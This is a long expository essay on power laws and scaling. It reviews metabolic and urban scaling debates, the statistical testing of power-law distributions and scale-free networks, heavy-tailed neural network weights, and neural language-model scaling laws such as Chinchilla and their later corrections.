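Savage and colleagues nevertheless defend the general approach. They point out that critics were wrong to say the model can produce only an exponent of 3/4, and that supply networks could still control metabolism even if some of the other assumptions are false. Kolokotrones and colleagues tried changing one of those assumptions, so that the friction zone takes up a fixed fraction of the levels instead of a fixed number. The predicted curve then bends in the right direction and fits the data almost as well as their own. This change keeps the central idea, but they proposed it after seeing the curvature, and they wanted a more detailed calculation of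 energy losses to check whether it was physically realistic.

Other theories can also produce a rising slope. Painter divides the body into tissues, some of which, like muscle, grow roughly in proportion to body mass, while the linings of the skin and gut grow more slowly. In a sum of power laws with different exponents, the term with the largest exponent makes up a growing share of the total as size increases, so the slope rises. *An explanation of the relationship between mass, metabolic rate and characteristic length* summarizes another proposal, in which the exponent varies between 2/3 and 1 depending on whether an animal's surface or its volume limits its metabolism more. The curvature is evidence against the original WBE model, but it doesn't show which theory should replace it.

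*The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* reports an average slope close to 2/3 for mammals living in the wild, even though it covers about the same range of masses as the study by Kolokotrones and colleagues. It favours a theory in which how fast an animal can get rid of heat limits its metabolic rate.

The question remains open. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* describes the relation between size and metabolic rate as well characterized but "arguably, never explained". *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) returns to blood vessels and gives a formula for the exponent:

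β = dα / (2d + α)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and α is the exponent for which the branches' radii at a fork, each raised to the power α, add up to the parent's radius raised to the same power. In three dimensions, β is 3/4 when α is 2 and 1 when α is 3. The paper presents this as a reversal of the WBE model, which it says assumed an α of 3. According to Savage and colleagues, however, the model used 2 for large vessels and 3 only for small ones, and the formula follows from the same arithmetic as the original derivation. The new work makes the dependence on α explicit, but the basic explanation for 3/4 is still the one from 1997.

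### Cities as scaled versions of one another

West and several colleagues next asked whether cities follow scaling laws as mammals do. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected data from the United States, Europe and China and fitted a power law of population to each quantity. Some of their results were:

| Quantity | Exponent | 95% interval | Cities |
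|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | 331 in the US |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | 287 in the US |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | 361 in the US |
| Total housing | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 | 316 in the US |
| Length of electrical cables | 0.87 | 0.82–0.92 | 380 in Germany |
| Road surface | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | 29 in Germany |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | 318 in the US |

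By these figures, wages per head are about 9 per cent higher in a city twice as large. Bettencourt and colleagues sorted the quantities into three groups. The exponents are around 0.8 for infrastructure, near 1 for things that each person needs, such as a home, and between about 1.1 and 1.3 for the products of social life, such as wages and patents. They called these groups universality classes, but the term is looser here than in physics. The confidence intervals for the wage and patent exponents do not overlap, although both belong to the same group.

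The usual explanation is that people who live close together meet more often. *A model of urban scaling laws based on distance dependent interactions* traces this idea to the writer Jane Jacobs, who saw cities as places that bring people together. More encounters lead to more trade and inventions, but also more crime and disease. A denser population can also share the same roads and cables. *How the geometry of cities explains urban scaling laws* (2019) derives the exponents above and below 1, and the relation between them, from the fractal geometry of cities.

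Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, cite a theory in which the exponent for social and economic activity is about 1 + 1/6, or 1.17. That value is between the 2007 estimates for wages and patents, and outside both confidence intervals. They caution that the theory concerns general quantities, such as a city's rate of innovation, for which patents are only a stand-in. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test.

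The 2007 paper assumes that a city spends its resources on maintaining its present population and adding new people. If resources grow more slowly than population (an exponent below 1), the city eventually stops growing, as an animal does. If they grow faster (an exponent above 1), the equation gives an infinite population after a finite time. No real city can reach that point, so the paper concludes that a growing city needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. *A unified theory of urban living* (Bettencourt and West, *Nature*, 2010) went further, claiming that "size is the major determinant of most characteristics of a city", with history, geography and design secondary.

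### Output per head and the edges of cities

Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, tested this claim on the economic output of 366 American metropolitan areas. A power law with an exponent of 1.12 accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of total output. But a city with ten times as many people will have roughly ten times the output under almost any theory. Shalizi calculated that population would still account for 94 per cent of that variation even if output per head were unrelated to city size.

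Output per head is therefore a better test, and the power law accounted for only 24 per cent of its variation. The power law would predict a randomly chosen city's output per head to within about 26 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for guessing the same value for every city. Other curves fitted equally well, including one that levels off in the largest cities. When Shalizi generated artificial data from that curve and fitted a power law to total output, the exponent was again 1.12.

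Shalizi offered an older explanation from economic geography. A surgeon takes years to train and needs a large population to draw patients from, so specialists tend to gather in large cities. Using the 133 cities with complete data, he added the shares of four specialized sectors to the model: information technology, finance, professional services and company management. The exponent for output per head fell from 0.12 to almost exactly zero. Once these shares are known, a city's population adds almost nothing to a prediction of its output per head. Size may still matter, because a large population may be what allows a city to support the specialists.

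Bettencourt and colleagues replied in their 2013 paper that some of the alternative curves make absurd predictions for small towns. They fitted a logarithmic curve to murders in Brazil's metropolitan areas, and it predicted no murders in towns of fewer than 14,454 people. The power law did reasonably well for such towns. This is a good argument against the logarithmic curve, but it does not apply to the curve that levels off, which gives small towns a positive output. They also stressed that scaling describes an average over cities and was never meant to determine each one exactly. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (2010), Bettencourt, Lobo and others had made a practical case for using that average as a baseline, because rankings by output per head mix up the advantage that all large cities share with whatever a particular city does well.

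A further difficulty is that cities, unlike animals, have no natural boundary. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues, 2013) divided England and Wales into 8,850 small districts and formed cities by joining neighbouring districts that were densely enough populated. It then added districts from which enough people commuted to each city. Varying the density and commuting thresholds produced more than 20,000 different maps of cities.

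Most quantities grew in proportion to population. The exponent for total income stayed close to 1 on all the maps, although the theory predicts a value above 1. The exponent for patents varied with where the city boundaries were drawn and with the minimum population for inclusion. It was above 1 for cities of more than 10,000 people, but could not be distinguished from 1 for those of more than 50,000. Some places with over 180,000 people produced no patents in ten years, while Cambridge produced far more than its size would suggest.

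Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn argue that badly drawn boundaries push measured exponents towards 1. Suppose the true exponent is 1.15 and a map merges two separate cities of equal size. Together they produce twice as much as either one, but a single city of their combined size would produce 2^1.15, or about 2.2, times as much. The merged city looks less productive than expected for its size, which flattens the fitted line. Splitting a city into rich and poor districts can have a similar effect.

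Bad boundaries could explain an exponent near 1 on some maps, but they are less likely to explain it on all 20,000. Arcaute and colleagues also found no support for the expected exponents when they used the European Union's official city definitions, the kind used in the 2007 study, though these cover only 21 cities in England and Wales. They suggest instead that London may dominate the country so heavily that its other cities do not work as separate economies. *Rich and Poor Cities in Europe* (2016) suggests that economic development may also matter. Its data on 248 cities in the European Union suggest that output grows faster than population in economies that are still developing, and that this is not a permanent feature of cities.

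The work on metabolism has held up better than the work on cities, even though its central number turned out to be wrong for most mammals. West, Brown and Enquist stated their assumptions precisely enough for others to identify the problematic ones, and biologists can test the assumptions further by measuring real vessels. In 2008, few such measurements existed beyond the heart arteries of humans, rats and pigs and the lungs of armadillos. Urban researchers have found that larger cities are often richer per head, but the size of this effect depends on the country and on where researchers draw city boundaries. They will need to agree on what counts as a city before they can test a theory of the effect's exponent.

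## Testing for power laws and finding their causes

The scaling laws of organisms and cities relate two quantities, such as body mass and metabolic rate. A power law can also describe how common different sizes are, as Pareto's did for fortunes and Auerbach's for towns. The probability density at size x is then proportional to x^(−α), and the share of cases larger than x is:

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1))

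Here x_min is the size at which the power law begins, which is needed because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. With α = 3, one case in 100 is more than ten times x_min, and one in 10,000 is more than 100 times x_min. Researchers reported such distributions for earthquakes, wars, book sales and the links between websites. Their usual evidence was that the data formed what looked like a straight line on logarithmic axes.

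### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Several other distributions also look straight over a limited range. The most troublesome is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent random factors multiply one another. On logarithmic axes its density is a parabola, with this slope at size x:

slope = −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. A tenfold increase in x changes the slope by only 2.3/σ². If μ is 0.3 and σ is 2, the slope is −1.6 at x = 15 and −2.2 at x = 150, and random scatter easily hides this slight bend. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, plotted 100 values from this lognormal, 100 from a power law and 100 from an exponential distribution, and all three graphs looked roughly straight.

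Measuring the slope with a ruler or an ordinary least-squares fit adds a further error. The largest sizes are rare, so their counts fluctuate most, but the fit gives them the same weight as the other points. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a line through the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5, with a stated uncertainty of only 0.1. Goldstein, Morris and Yen found a similar bias in a simple experiment, reported in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*.

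Clauset and colleagues instead choose the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. This maximum-likelihood estimate is:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

The sum runs over the n values that are at least x_min. For the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, with x_min = 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and the estimate is 1.96. Its standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.48, so four values hardly constrain the exponent. With 10,000 values, the standard error would be about 0.01.

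The choice of x_min matters just as much. If it is too low, the fit includes data that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit leaves out data that do. Clauset and colleagues try many values of x_min, fit an exponent for each, and measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted power law. They keep the x_min with the smallest gap. In their trials, this method worked well when about 1,000 or more values were above x_min.

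The formula gives an exponent for any data, so the next step is to check whether the power law is plausible. A computer draws thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fits a new power law to each. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie further from their own best fit than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value does not confirm the power law, because almost any small sample passes the test.

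Finally, they compare the power law with rivals such as the lognormal by calculating how probable the data are under each. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the rival does. If it is too close to zero, its sign could be due to chance, and the comparison is inconclusive.

They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had believed to follow power laws. Seven failed the plausibility test, including earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans. The other 17 passed, but usually at least one competing distribution could not be ruled out. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 sets, the sizes of files sent over the web, which had also failed the power-law test. The sizes of American towns passed, but only for the 580 largest of 19,447, and a lognormal described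 those about equally well. They found only the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* convincing, although the direct comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive even there.

How much a distribution's actual form matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to protect a network from overload may only need to know that the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning very large values are much more common than in an exponential distribution. Someone who wants to predict earthquakes larger than any on record, or to infer the mechanism at work, needs to know the actual form.

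### The dispute over scale-free networks

The same question divided researchers who study networks. A node's degree is the number of links it has. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that degrees followed a power law in three different networks, and argued that the pattern was universal. Under a power law, the ratio of nodes with 20 links to nodes with 30 is the same as the ratio of nodes with 200 links to nodes with 300, so such networks became known as scale-free. Holme (2019) recalls in *Rare and everywhere* that much of the idea's early appeal came from complexity science.

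Barabási and Albert explained the pattern by preferential attachment, a version of "the rich get richer". New nodes join one at a time, each bringing q links, and they attach to an existing node with a probability proportional to its degree. After t nodes have joined, the network has about qt links and so 2qt link-ends. A node with k links holds a share k/(2qt) of these, and it therefore gains new links at this rate:

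dk/dt = q × k/(2qt) = k/(2t)

The solution for a node that joined at time s is k = q√(t/s). In a network of 10,000 nodes, the 100th to join has on average ten times as many links as it began with, and the 2,500th has twice as many. A node has more than k links if it joined before time t(q/k)². The share of such nodes is (q/k)², so the share with exactly k links falls as k^(−3). Price's network of citations between scientific papers came decades before the 1999 paper. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes it as probably the earliest published example of a scale-free network.

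Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on 928 network data sets. Some of these contain several lists of degrees, such as incoming and outgoing links, so most of the criteria apply to at least half of a network's lists. The survey also included many networks formed by fungi and slime moulds, which made up 28 per cent of the total and all failed. Leaving them out changes the percentages considerably:

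| Category | Requirement | All networks | Without fungal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Meets the "strong" criteria for at least 90% of its lists | 4% | 5% |
| Strong | "Weak", with an exponent between 2 and 3 and no better-fitting rival | 10% | 13% |
| Weak | "Weakest", with at least 50 nodes in the power-law range | 19% | 27% |
| Weakest | The test does not reject a power law | 29% | 40% |
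| Super-weak | No rival fits better, even if the power law fits badly | 46% | 65% |
| Not scale-free | Neither "weakest" nor "super-weak" | 49% | about 29% |

The lognormal was a better fit than the power law for 48 per cent of the networks and a worse fit for 12 per cent, and the comparison was inconclusive for the rest. Even the exponential, which has no heavy tail, was a better fit than the power law more often than a worse one. No social network reached the "strong" category, but 28 per cent of technological networks did. Broido and Clauset concluded that no single mechanism could explain such varied results.

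According to Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks*, network scientists largely accepted the statistics but argued about what they meant. The most common objection, as Holme describes it, is that "scale-free" strictly applies only to infinitely large networks. On this view, a network qualifies if its degrees would approach a power law as it kept growing by the same process, even if it fails a test today. This definition is reasonable for a mathematical model, where the growth process is known. For a real network, someone would have to infer the process and extrapolate it, which Holme points out is strictly impossible if nobody recorded the growth.

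Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, objected instead to the demand for a pure power law. Even preferential attachment does not produce one exactly, since its degree distribution deviates at small k. They therefore allow any distribution of the form:

P(K > k) = ℓ(k) · k^(−(γ − 1))

The function ℓ(k) must vary so slowly, as a logarithm does, that doubling k leaves it practically unchanged when k is very large. They estimated γ by three methods and called a network power-law if all three estimates were below 5, a limit they admit is arbitrary. By this standard, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined were power-law.

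The wider definition is standard in statistics, but it lets ℓ(k) take any shape up to an arbitrarily large k. Any finite list of degrees is therefore compatible with distributions both inside and outside the definition. Voitalov and colleagues accept that this makes a hypothesis test impossible. Their estimates can show that a power law is a useful description, but nothing in the data could prove it wrong.

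Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, borrowed a test from the physics of critical points. If a network of N nodes departs from a power law only because it is finite, the share of nodes with at least k links should be:

P(k, N) = k^(−γ) · f(k·N^d)

Here d is a negative exponent and f describes the cut-off at large degrees. The researchers took random samples of a quarter, half and three quarters of each network's nodes, and checked whether rescaling by γ and d made the curves for all sizes overlap. Networks built by preferential attachment passed, as they should, but some networks with a very broad lognormal degree distribution also passed. Of 185 real networks, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, 27 per cent passed strongly, 23 per cent passed weakly and 50 per cent failed.

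All three surveys found some support for a power law in about half of their networks, but this agreement means little because they used different criteria and data. The variation between types of network is more useful. Computer networks often pass the tests and road networks rarely do, which is hard to reconcile with the original claim of a universal pattern.

### Power laws with ordinary causes

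Even a power law that passes every test need not come from a critical point, because much simpler processes also produce power laws. *The Genealogy of Complexity* calls inferring a critical point from a power law "affirming the consequent".

Imagine a large number of businesses that all start at size 1 and grow at a steady rate g. Each stops growing at a random moment, with a constant probability m per year. The chance that a business is still growing after t years is e^(−mt). A business that stops at time T has size e^(gT), which is larger than x if T is greater than (ln x)/g. Therefore:

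P(X > x) = e^(−m·(ln x)/g) = x^(−m/g)

This is an exact power law. If businesses grow by 5 per cent a year and have a 10 per cent chance per year of stopping, one in 100 ends up more than ten times its starting size. If they grow by 10 per cent instead, one in ten does. The businesses never interact, and no critical point is involved. Unlike the universal exponents of percolation, this exponent depends directly on the two rates, so two industries with the same exponent would only have the same ratio of stopping rate (m) to growth rate (g).

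Random typing works in much the same way. Suppose a typist hits each of 26 letter keys and the space bar with equal probability. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the frequency of each word by 27. The frequency of a word therefore falls with its rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of −ln 27/ln 26, or about −1.01. Real texts also have an exponent near −1, but people do not write by hitting keys at random, so even a convincing power law is weak evidence about the process that produced it.

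Several mechanisms can also produce power laws in networks. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident. Every protein that interacted with the original gene's product then gains a partner, so proteins that already have many partners are more likely to gain another. In another proposal, *highly optimized tolerance*, power laws result from designing a system to withstand particular hazards. Lynn, Holmes and Palmer (2024) showed in *Emergent scale-free networks* that networks can become scale-free without growing, if links keep detaching from random nodes and reattaching partly by preference for well-connected ones. Broido and Clauset accept that preferential attachment operates in citation networks, but warn that researchers generally cannot identify the mechanism from degrees alone.

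### Heavy tails in neural network weights

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney made a similar claim about neural networks in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), proposing that training leaves a heavy-tailed pattern in each layer's weights. If they are right, one could judge a network by examining its weights, without any test data.

The weights of a layer form a matrix W with N rows and M columns. The method calculates the M eigenvalues λ of this matrix:

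X = WᵀW/N

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer stretches its input along one direction. If W is square and its entries are random with a variance of 1, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4, with a sharp upper edge. Training pushes some of them far beyond that edge. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law, λ^(−α), to the largest eigenvalues, using the procedure of Clauset and colleagues to estimate both α and where the tail starts. They regard values of α between 2 and 6 as typical of well-trained layers. Values above 6 suggest that a layer has learned too little, and values below 2 suggest that it has fitted its training data too closely.

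*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) examined nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network architectures. For 70 to 80 per cent of them, α was between 2 and 4, and smaller values were associated with better performance on new data. But pooling models can mislead. The proponents' own *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) reported a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

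In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to explain why α should track quality. They start from a standard model in statistical physics, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher", and derive a formula for how much each layer contributes to accuracy. They propose two conditions for ideal learning in a layer. The first is that α = 2. The second is that the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably normalized, multiply to 1 (as 4, 1 and 0.25 do), which they describe as equivalent to one step of renormalization. The two conditions agreed well in a small three-layer network.

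The derivation goes beyond fitting a line, but it takes a layer's measured eigenvalues as input, so it does not predict from the data and training method which exponent a layer will have. Other researchers have proposed different origins for the heavy tails. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that random multiplication during training can give individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution, but leaves open whether this explains the eigenvalues. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that a power law with an exponential cut-off can describe the eigenvalues better than a pure power law.

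It is also doubtful that the tails are power laws. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) estimated the exponent at different points along the tail. A true power law would give a stable value over a long stretch, but in most of the networks tested the value kept changing, and p-values also counted against a power law. After training, most of the singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW) still behaved like those of a random matrix, and only the largest seemed to carry learned information.

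Martin and Hinrichs reply that the search probably failed because one must estimate α and the start of the tail together. This is a fair point about fitting, but a long power-law tail should have given a stable exponent wherever the tail was assumed to start. They also acknowledge that two different starting points sometimes fit almost equally well. A layer with 512 inputs has at most 512 eigenvalues, fewer than the 1,000 or so tail values that Clauset and colleagues needed for reliable results. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared distributions for the matrices used in attention. The power law fit some of them clearly better than the exponential did, but, as is common, it was hard to distinguish from the lognormal.

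The metric might still be useful if α tracked quality for some other reason. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) found that heavy tails help only when they line up with the relevant features of the data. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) trained 100 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent. The average α was between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer, as the theory predicts. They then reset the weights of single layers to their values from before training. Many networks remained accurate even though α in the reset layer moved far outside the range of 2 to 6.

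When the researchers replaced a layer with new random weights, some networks lost most of their accuracy while α stayed near 5. This is harder to explain away than the earlier, opposite result, which could mean that α had correctly indicated an untrained layer the network did not need. The researchers also found that α does not distinguish layers a network needs from layers it can do without. Tests on larger image and language models, including GPT-2, supported their conclusions.

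Related metrics that depend on the size of the eigenvalues have a simpler flaw. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 makes the first layer's eigenvalues 100 times larger but doesn't change any output. This rescaling doesn't change the exponent α, so Mason-Williams and colleagues tested it differently, by training networks with α held fixed in every layer, at values from 2 to 20. They concluded that networks can perform well with α outside the supposedly good range, and that trained networks often fall within it partly because engineers start them from similar random weights.

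## Scaling laws of neural networks

Another power law in deep learning has held up much better than the one in network weights. A neural network's loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the network, its training data and the computing power used for training all grow. Language model developers use this curve to plan their largest training runs. Simon and colleagues compare it to Boyle's and Ohm's laws, which scientists found by measurement and explained only later.

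### The formula and how to spend a computing budget

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and choosing the values that best fit the results. If a is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by a little over a fifth.

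A developer usually knows the computing budget C, the total number of arithmetic operations, before training starts. For each token, a network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and roughly twice as much work again to calculate the gradient. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed budget, a network twice as large can therefore train on only half as many tokens. To find the best compromise, replace D with C/(6N) in the formula for the loss and set the slope with respect to N to zero. The result is:

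a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At this point, 1 per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1 per cent more data. Solving for N and D gives:

N = G·(C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(a/(a+b))

Here G is (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the best network size and amount of data both grow as the square root of the budget. With a budget 100 times as large, the best network should then be ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text.

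For a worked example, take Gopher, a model that DeepMind trained with 5.76 × 10^23 operations. The best available constants, which other researchers fitted in 2024, are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Gopher's budget, they give an ideal size of about 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached a similar answer with their own methods and trained a model close to it, called Chinchilla. The formula gives these losses:

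| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Calculated optimum | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.97 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, so most of its avoidable loss came from the data term. Correcting this lowers the total loss only slightly, from 2.00 to 1.97, which raises the typical probability given to the correct next token from 13.5 per cent to about 13.9 per cent. But most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can remove. Chinchilla's design removes about 14 per cent of the rest without using more compute. Ten times the compute, used in the best way, would remove about a third.

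### A history of corrections

The constants in the scaling laws, and the advice based on them, have changed several times. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on increasingly large portions of each dataset, starting at around 0.1 per cent and roughly doubling each time, and searched for the best network size for each portion. The search took about 50 years of processor time in total.

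The error fell as a power law with more data in all four fields, but with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, while existing theories predicted −0.5 or −1. Halving the error takes four times as much data at an exponent of −0.5, but about 225 times as much at −0.128, the value for translation. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that such results did not let anyone predict the error of a particular network, and studied the effects of network size and data together.

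In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss fell as N^(−0.076) when only the number of parameters N limited it, as D^(−0.095) when only the amount of data D did, and as C^(−0.050) when only the computing power C did. The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which holds for gases of quite different molecules, and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying these laws.

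"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger networks. With ten times the computing power, a developer should train a network about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

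Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their formulas would contradict each other. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from computing power would eventually fall below the lowest loss predicted for that amount of data. They expected this at around a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 operations, though either number could be off by a factor of ten. Training Gopher took two-thirds as many operations.

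Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated in three ways how best to split a compute budget between network size and training data. They tracked the loss during training to find which network had the lowest loss at each budget, compared networks of different sizes trained on the same budget, and fitted the formula for L(N, D). All three methods indicated that size and data should grow in about equal proportion as the budget increases.

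Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually so that a network can settle. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their networks. Partway through such a schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be after a shorter run with a schedule fitted to its length. Measuring the loss then makes smaller amounts of data look less useful than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that the best network size departs slightly from a power law at large amounts of computation, and many of the earlier networks had been very small.

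Chinchilla tested the new advice at a scale well beyond that of the models used in the fit. It used as much training compute as Gopher but was a quarter of the size. On MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

Another cause of the disagreement was how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in a language model's vocabulary, because their power laws looked cleaner without it. One of their smallest networks had about 6.4 million parameters in the table and 0.4 million elsewhere, while in their largest the table added only about 5 per cent. Leaving it out makes small networks look much smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with the compute budget.

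Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced this effect with transformers of only two layers. The best model size grew as C^0.74 when they didn't count the embedding table, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, and at about the same rate as the data when they did. But their exponent for data without the table was 0.39, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.27. They did not have to change the learning-rate schedule, though they think it may matter more in deeper networks.

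The constants themselves also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had no access to the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a published graph, using the position and colour of each dot. They then fitted the formula again:

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 fit | Standard error (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
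| a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The old constants imply that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla, in line with their two other methods, and the new constants also give about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all data points instead of adding them up, giving a value so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the problem, since it changes the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The original confidence intervals should have been a warning, because intervals that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

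*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found that its main recommendation was still reliable.

Even after the corrections, the later formula has an exponent of 0.348 for size, while Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076. Most of the gap arises because Kaplan and colleagues did not include E. With the 2024 constants and unlimited data, the loss would fall from 2.61 at 100 million parameters to 2.17 at a billion. A power law without E that passes through both points has an exponent of 0.080. The formula with E is a curve on logarithmic axes, and a straight line through part of it gives a much smaller exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out E nearly halved the exponent for Pythia, a family of six language models.

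### Explanations for the exponents

A good fit does not explain why the loss follows a power law or why the exponents have the values they do. The proposed explanations make different predictions.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan start from the dimension of the data. A photograph can contain a million pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Call that number d. Suppose a network with N parameters divides the d-dimensional space of inputs into about N regions and fits a simple linear function in each one. The width of a region is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear fit grows as the square of this width, and the squared error as its fourth power, so:

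L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

The theory requires d to be about 11 if the exponent is 0.348, and about 53 if it is 0.076. To test the theory, researchers have to measure d separately and know which exponent to compare it with.

A second explanation relies on power laws in the task. In the theory of very wide networks that Peraza Coppola and colleagues used, where the variance of mode k falls as k^(−1−α), a network with P examples can learn the modes up to about k = P^(1/(1+α)). If the squared size of mode k in the correct answer falls as k^(−1−δ), the modes it has not yet learned add up to an error of:

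error ∝ P^(−δ/(1+α))

With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the exponent is 0.25. For a fixed kernel, researchers can measure α and δ without training the network. But language models develop new features during training, such as representations of grammar, so a theory that assumes a fixed kernel describes them poorly.

Eric Michaud and colleagues instead propose that a network learns separate skills in order, from the most often useful to the least. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−s). After the network has learned n skills, the remaining ones contribute a loss proportional to n^(−s). If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the loss falls with network size with exponent s. If the network must also see every skill a certain number of times, rare skills need more data, and n grows only as D^(1/(1+s)), where D is the amount of training data.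 The loss then falls with data with exponent s/(1+s).

In this simple version, a size exponent of 0.348 therefore implies a data exponent of 0.26. The 2022 fit gave 0.285, which was fairly close, but the 2024 fit gives 0.366, about five standard errors away. The idea of separate skills could still be right if some skills need more parameters than others, but its prediction would then be less definite.

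In 2025 Liu and colleagues suggested superposition as a cause of scaling laws. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if their directions are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular, which makes the features interfere slightly. For random directions in a layer of width m, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so the resulting loss falls as 1/m even if nothing in the data follows a power law. When depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as m³, so the exponent for model size is 1/3, close to the 0.348 of the 2024 fit. This result is attractive because it requires no fitting, but the argument gives no exponent for data.

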